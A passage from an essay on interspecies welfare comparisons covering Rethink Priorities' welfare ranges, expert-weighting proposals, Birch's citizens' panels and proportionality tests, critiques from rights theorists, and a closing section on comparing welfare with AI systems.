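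In 2019 Browning thought equal consideration was perhaps the best option. In her 2023 paper, she says the choice should depend on the circumstances and asks people to state their assumptions. A mistake in spending the zoo's budget would be tolerable, since some animals would benefit either way.

### Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has tried to supply the missing numbers for comparing welfare across species. In *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates*, Fischer (2023) estimates the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species as fractions of the human range. The estimates rest on the assumptions that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them. Another Rethink Priorities report assumes that valence has a single dimension and refers readers to Browning's thesis for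 reasons to accept this.

There is no agreed measure of how intense an animal's feelings can be, so the researchers began with theories that feelings serve functions such as guiding decisions or helping animals learn. They searched the literature for over 100 proxies, traits that might vary with those functions. One is reversal learning, the ability to stop a response that used to bring a reward and switch to another. They combined the results using several models and ran simulations to produce a range of estimates. They then adjusted the estimates for the probability that each species is sentient, and used the flicker rates that Dung also discusses to adjust for possible differences in the speed of experience.

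| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
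| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The median for chickens means roughly that a chicken's best and worst feelings are a third as intense as a human's, after the adjustments. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. To value a reform, analysts combine the range with an estimate of how far the reform moves each animal along it. Suppose a human's welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5. If leaving a cage raises a hen from −2.5 to −1.25, she gains 1.25 units. A year of full human health is worth 50 units, so each year outside the cage is worth 0.025 healthy human years. The result also depends on where zero falls in the hen's range. If her range ran from −9 to 1, the same proportional move, from halfway to a quarter of the way towards her worst state, would be worth 0.045, nearly twice as much.

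The estimates for chickens vary by a factor of more than 400, and the upper estimate for shrimp is higher than the one for pigs. Some of this uncertainty comes from doubt about whether the animals are sentient. Gaps in research also affect the order of the medians, because the method treats missing data as evidence against sentience and for larger differences in range. Rethink Priorities suspects that carp and salmon score below pigs and chickens largely for this reason. It also finds it implausible that bees have larger ranges than salmon, but kept that result because it had no principled way to correct it.

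The table omits lions and lungfish, but pigs and salmon can serve as crude substitutes. The median for salmon is about 11% of the median for pigs. That is just enough to favour the fish if every animal gains the same share of its range, but not enough if the gains are 20% and 30%. The intervals are so wide that either answer could easily be wrong.

The estimates also depend on a form of the equal-response assumption. Browning argues that a trait can serve as a proxy for capacity only if it has the same relationship to capacity in every species. For example, if bees and pigs both show reversal learning, it must be evidence of a similar capacity in each. Using many proxies reduces the error from a few irrelevant ones, but it does not help if the whole set fails to track intensity. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that it has no independent way to check its results.

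It calls the figures placeholders, though the best available, and argues that many decisions can't wait for better research. That is a reasonable defence of using them provisionally. In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) considers the project the most comprehensive attempt so far to compare species, but thinks its results are trusted too much by many effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of helping others.

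### Weights from a panel of experts

Alexandra Schnell, who co-wrote "Dimensions of Animal Consciousness" (2020), later worked with seven others on *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* (Gaffney, Lavery et al., 2023), which proposes a method for estimating welfare ranges. The 2023 paper cites the five dimensions as evidence that experience differs between species, but its method produces an overall estimate for each species. This is consistent with the 2020 paper, which rejected a single ranking of consciousness, not of welfare.

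The estimate does need weights, however, which would come from a panel of experts. Each expert would judge how much every proxy matters, see an anonymous summary of the others' answers and then revise their own. A computer would then pick one expert's weights and one published result for each proxy, and take the weighted average. Repeating this at least 10,000 times, with a new pick each time, would produce a distribution of possible welfare ranges.

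Gaffney and colleagues accept that comparing the intensity of feelings across species is extremely difficult. They suggest that experts could give very low weights to any proxy for intensity, so that poor data would have little effect on the result. But if welfare depends on how good or bad experiences feel, intensity is central to what a welfare range measures. With such low weights, the estimate would depend mainly on other traits, whose connection with intensity is uncertain. The spread of results would reflect disagreement among the experts and studies, but not the possibility that they all share a mistaken assumption.

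## 2024 to 2026: The Edge of Sentience and the dispute over a common currency

Gaffney and colleagues would have experts choose the weights that turn an animal's traits into a welfare range. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) objects to experts choosing these weights when the result will settle public policy. The book concerns beings whose sentience is uncertain, such as octopuses, insects, people with severe brain injuries and possible future AI systems. Birch calls a being a sentience candidate if its sentience is a realistic possibility and there is enough evidence to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. Scientific experts judge which beings qualify, but the dispute is about how much people should then give up to protect them.

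### The case against the WELLBY

One way to decide is to express every cost and benefit in a single unit. Some of Birch's colleagues at the London School of Economics (LSE) favour the WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life-year, which resembles the quality-adjusted life-year of health economics. The right precautions would be those that produced the most WELLBYs. Experts would only have to apply the formula correctly, so their own values supposedly wouldn't affect the result.

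Birch replies that constructing the unit already involves value judgments. A unit that counts only pleasant and unpleasant experiences, for example, leaves out anything else that people think makes a life go well, and many people reasonably reject such a narrow view. This objection applies even to policies that affect only humans, and it would remain even if scientists could measure every animal's feelings perfectly. Birch's own framework also starts from suffering, but only as a minimum. He thinks people with very different ethical views can agree that causing gratuitous suffering is wrong without agreeing that nothing else matters.

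Measurement is a further problem. Researchers who study human well-being rely heavily on questionnaires, which animals can't fill in.

Someone would also have to set an exchange rate between species. Birch asks whether a dog's WELLBY is worth the same as a human's or seven times as much. Suppose a law would give dogs 100 WELLBYs and take 300 from humans. The law would produce a net loss of 200 WELLBYs at the first rate and a net gain of 400 at the second. Birch cites Browning's work on comparisons between species and concludes that there is not enough reason to favour any one rule over the others.

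In a footnote, Birch says he prefers the term "value conflict" to "value incommensurability" because the second term suggests that values cannot be weighed against each other. He thinks they can be weighed in many ways, and that the real question is who chooses among those ways. If expert advisers choose without democratic scrutiny, the result is what he calls the "tyranny of expert values". His example is the British government's decision to close schools in March 2020, when its scientific advisers implicitly judged that a shortage of intensive care beds would be worse than the harm to children. Birch objects to a small group making that judgement for everyone, but does not say the judgement was wrong. He would not leave it to professional ethicists either, because he doubts that they have special knowledge of the correct weights.

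The objection is therefore narrower than it seems. If a representative assembly openly debated the exchange rate for dogs and settled on three, the complaint about experts would not apply. The evidence would still not favour three over two, but the public would have made the choice and could revise it.

### Four tests for a citizens' panel

Birch proposes giving these decisions to citizens' panels of at least 150 people, selected at random to represent the population. They would hear evidence together, deliberate in groups of 10 to 25 and then vote. The panels could also add members to speak for those who can't take part, including animals. Elected politicians could still accept, amend or reject the panels' recommendations.

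The panel would apply four tests to each option, and an option that passed all four would count as proportionate:

| Test | What experts supply | What the panel decides |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility in principle | Which legal rights the measure would restrict, and its likely harms | Whether it departs too far from shared moral values to consider further |
| Adequacy | How far each option would reduce the risk, and how confident they are | How much risk is acceptable |
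| Reasonable necessity | The harms and costs of each adequate option | Whether people can justify those harms and costs to those who bear them |
| Consistency | How society handles comparable risks, and any new risks the measure would create | Whether to resolve an inconsistency by changing the measure or past practice |

If no option can bring the risk down to an acceptable level, the adequate option is the permissible one that reduces it most. The necessity test rules out measures that go beyond what adequacy requires. For example, the European Union banned three pesticides that scientists had linked to the collapse of bee colonies, rather than all synthetic pesticides. A panel that wanted a wider ban would have had to explain why the narrow one was not enough.

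Birch allows experts to present the results of cost-benefit analysis when the panel considers adequacy and reasonable necessity, as long as the panel can examine the value judgements behind those results and is free to disagree.

Experts could still influence the outcome by choosing the options. Birch notes that experts drew up the shortlists for Climate Assembly UK, a national citizens' assembly, and that some radical proposals seem never to have reached its members. He proposes publishing each shortlist well in advance and letting outside groups add feasible options.

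### Octopus farms and patients with brain injuries

Two of Birch's proposals show that this approach can support specific recommendations without a score that compares species. One is a ban on octopus farming. Octopuses are mostly solitary and become aggressive when crowded. They injure their soft skin easily, and under stress they sometimes eat their own arms. Public aquaria keep them in separate tanks with shelter and things to explore, which a farm could not afford to do on a large scale.

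Birch offers the ban as a proposal for a panel to debate, but the case fits the tests well. For most new kinds of animal farming, he prefers a licence that commits the company to a code of good practice. He thinks anyone who accepts farming mammals and birds under welfare standards would be inconsistent to ban these new kinds outright. For octopuses, a licence is inadequate because no commercially realistic farm could follow an honest code. A ban would also cost little in most countries, which have no established octopus industry. The panel could reach a decision without knowing whether an octopus can suffer as much as a pig.

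However, the low cost makes this an easy case. The consistency test could also raise a less comfortable question, since a panel that banned octopus farms for failing to meet reasonable welfare standards would have to ask whether existing chicken farms meet them.

The other proposal concerns patients who have sleep-wake cycles after a severe brain injury but show few or no signs of voluntary action. Doctors currently diagnose them as being in a vegetative state or in one of two grades of minimally conscious state. Specialists who recheck these diagnoses find that about 40% are wrong. Even a correct diagnosis may miss experiences that a patient can't express. In one study, a team led by Adrian Owen asked an outwardly unresponsive patient to answer questions by imagining playing tennis for "yes" and walking around the house for "no". The patient's answers, read from brain activity, were clear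 and accurate.

A later study by Jan Claassen and colleagues used scalp electrodes and found signs that 16 of 104 patients were responding to spoken commands, though the researchers estimated that about five of the 16 were due to chance. So Birch does not expect technology to remove the uncertainty. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he was not sure "level" was the right concept for these conditions.

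He would replace the three grades, in both treatment and law, with a profile of each patient's abilities and needs, written by doctors. A grimace would count as a sign of pain whatever the diagnosis, and the patient would receive pain relief. Birch, Schnell and Clayton applied much the same idea to species in 2020. Profiles work for patients because most care decisions concern one person. If two patients needed the only place in a rehabilitation unit, separate profiles would not determine who should get it.

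### Counting animals

The main drawback of having no common unit is that large numbers of animals may get too little weight. Fischer's remedy in *Beyond ordinal scales* is to measure welfare on a ratio scale, price each unit and multiply. If surveys suggest that the public values a ten-unit improvement in one chicken's welfare for a year at $1, the same improvement for 50 million chickens is worth $50 million.

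This method partly avoids Birch's complaint about experts, because the public sets the price. It also needs no exchange rate between species, because dollars measure what people would pay, not how a chicken's feelings compare with a human's. But experts still decide what counts as ten units, and chickens' welfare counts only as much as people are willing to pay for it.

A citizens' panel could consider numbers without such a scale. Experts could say that one reform would help 50 million hens and another only 50,000. But if the larger group would benefit slightly and the smaller one greatly, the panel would need some idea of the size of each benefit. Panel members might also neglect numbers, as people did in the survey about migratory birds. Birch's procedure allows experts to present a calculation like Fischer's, which could help correct this neglect. The two proposals are therefore compatible,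 but they differ over what should happen when the panel disagrees with the calculated total.

Fischer points out that any method without a common scale leaves difficult questions about how to balance the pros and cons. Birch thinks the public should answer those questions. Fischer also compares welfare scores to hospital triage, which sorts patients into red, yellow and green by how urgently they need care. Triage is useful because it ignores many differences between patients. The comparison supports simplifying welfare for practical purposes, but it does not support the ratio scale that Fischer wants, because the three colours form an ordinal scale.

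Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, show how much can depend on a single number. Suppose that moral concern should be proportional to a being's capacity for valenced experience, and that an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so together they count for as much as

10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹³ humans

which is more than a thousand times the human population. Protecting insects might then be humanity's most important task. If the fraction were a trillionth, all the insects together would count for only 10 million humans. Nobody can currently tell which figure is closer to the truth. One of the two philosophers is tempted to accept that humans do not deserve their usual priority, while the other would rather revise the principles that lead there.

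Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also argue that caution alone can't replace comparisons between species. If a runaway trolley will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour, it is not obvious which choice is the cautious one. If each ant counts for a millionth of a human, the colony counts for ten people. Birch argues that wrongly denying sentience usually does more harm than wrongly attributing it, but they reply that this depends on how often each mistake occurs and how bad it is. A panel could decide the ant case by vote, but its members would still be comparing the ants with the neighbour, however roughly.

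### What consistency requires

The consistency test raises the same difficulty. Birch wants any difference in how well the law protects two groups of animals to rest on evidence, not prejudice, and that seems to require some comparison between the groups.

In some cases the comparison is simple. In England, people who kill vertebrates in slaughterhouses need a certificate of competence, but anyone can order a live lobster online and kill it at home without training. Crabs and lobsters dropped into boiling water show intense nervous activity that can last for two and a half minutes. Birch proposes banning the boiling of live crabs and lobsters unless they are stunned first, and suggests a day's training for people who kill these animals. He only has to argue that lobsters are sentience candidates and that the suffering is avoidable, not that a lobster suffers as much as a lamb.

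This reasoning works when each species can have its own safeguards, but not when protecting one species places a large burden on another. Birch expects that a panel would reject bans on driving and on pesticides as not reasonably necessary, even though both kill enormous numbers of insects. He may be right, but such a panel would have judged that human mobility and food production outweigh those deaths, without stating how much weight it gave to insects and to humans.

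### Rights and the lowest common denominator

Some critics doubt that panels would do much for animals. Adenitire (2026), in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator*, worries that a search for common ground between deeply opposed views will produce only minimal protection. Adenitire thinks Birch makes this more likely by including among those views the position that animals have no moral status. Adenitire prefers a rights-based approach, which would protect animals better but is less likely to win acceptance. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also find it hard to imagine panels acting boldly against entrenched human interests.

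Birch has some evidence that the public can be more critical than experts. In 2021 and 2022 he answered questions from public panels on genome editing. Their members saw that breeding disease-resistant animals might reinforce intensive farming, whereas an expert report soon afterwards treated intensive farming as too entrenched to change. This is one person's account of one set of discussions, so it does not show what panels would usually do. Birch also accepts the risk that a panel could reach a bad verdict. If one decided that people could torture octopuses without limit, he would accept the force of that verdict for public policy, though not for his own conduct. He thinks no informed panel would decide this.

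By 1 December 2026, the journal *Animal Sentience* had listed 21 commentaries on the book, including Adenitire's, alongside Birch's summary of its argument, *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025). The list contained no reply from Birch. In a separate exchange about insects, Birch (2026), in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World*, explains why he rejects strong individual rights for them. A minor human interest can't override such a right, and a single insect almost never poses more than a minor risk to anyone's food or health. Insects are a serious threat only in large numbers, and killing them all because of their combined effect means no longer treating each one as having a right to life. Birch makes the same point about killing a whole population of dogs to prevent rabies.

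This is a good argument against giving insects the kind of right he describes, unless we are prepared to stop controlling crop pests. It has much less force against rights for farmed pigs or chickens, which people kill for reasons other than the danger they pose. It also does not answer Adenitire's worry that a panel might settle for too little. Others, including Cochrane (2026) in *In defence of sentient rights*, still defend rights for all sentient animals. Cochrane rejects the claim that differences in degree of sentience rule out equal rights.

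Birch also thinks people cannot avoid weighing harms against the reasons for accepting them. Hurn and Badman-King (2026), in *The ‘insect challenge’*, respond to him with the example of Skanda Vale, a religious community in Wales that tries to live without violence. They suggest looking for ways to reduce harm instead of ways to justify it. Birch replies that anyone who promises to reduce harm "as far as possible" must have some idea of which reasons are strong enough to justify going no further. Skanda Vale treats its animals with worming drugs that are toxic to dung beetles, so it has presumably judged that the animals' health matters more than the harm to the beetles. It reached that judgement without a common unit, as a citizens' panel would.

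### Welfare beyond pain

Bans on boiling lobsters and rules about pain relief aim to prevent suffering, but an animal free from pain may still have a poor life. In *Dimensional welfare beyond pain*, Lane and Clayton (2026) argue that the law should take this into account. They would combine the five dimensions of consciousness, which Clayton and two co-authors proposed in 2020, with the LSE criteria, a set of tests for sentience that focuses on pain. The criteria would establish that an animal's welfare is at stake, and a profile of its consciousness would then show where captivity makes its experience poorer. They call for legal standards of care for cephalopods, crabs, lobsters and other sentience candidates, with expert advice and regular review.

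This gives the 2020 profiles a practical use that requires no overall score. For example, a profile might draw keepers' attention to an octopus's sense of touch and lead them to provide more varied surfaces. But if welfare consists only of good and bad feelings, keepers would also need evidence that less varied sensory experience makes the octopus feel worse. Browning (2026), in *Mapping profiles of animal affect*, addresses this more directly by profiling animals' affect, or moods and emotions. These profiles could help identify each species' interests and the risks to its welfare.

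### Comparisons with AI

Birch's main example of a conflict without an agreed currency comes from artificial intelligence. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at, or knowingly risks, creating artificial consciousness. A ban might prevent terrible suffering in a new kind of being but might cost humans large economic gains. Birch sees no neutral unit for comparing the two. He leans towards licences and codes of practice, and would put both his proposal and Metzinger's to citizens' panels.

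In *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, Fischer and Sebo (2023) are more hopeful about a common scale. They argue that policymakers will eventually need one for humans, animals and AI systems, though welfare would be only one factor among several. They expect comparisons with AI systems to be harder than those between species, because AI systems lack the biology and evolutionary history that animals share.

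Birch warns that a system that has learned from human writing may describe feelings convincingly without having any. So although a chatbot, unlike a dog, can answer a questionnaire about its feelings, agreement between its answers and a person's would be poor evidence that they feel the same.

Fischer and Sebo respond to such doubts by arguing that even an unreliable comparison may be better than none. They imagine a firefighter who can save either an ant in a burning house or a virtual human in a burning virtual house, and who must decide either by rough signs, such as cognitive complexity, or by tossing a coin. Rough signs are better than a coin toss only if they have some connection with welfare, and nobody has yet shown that they do for AI systems.
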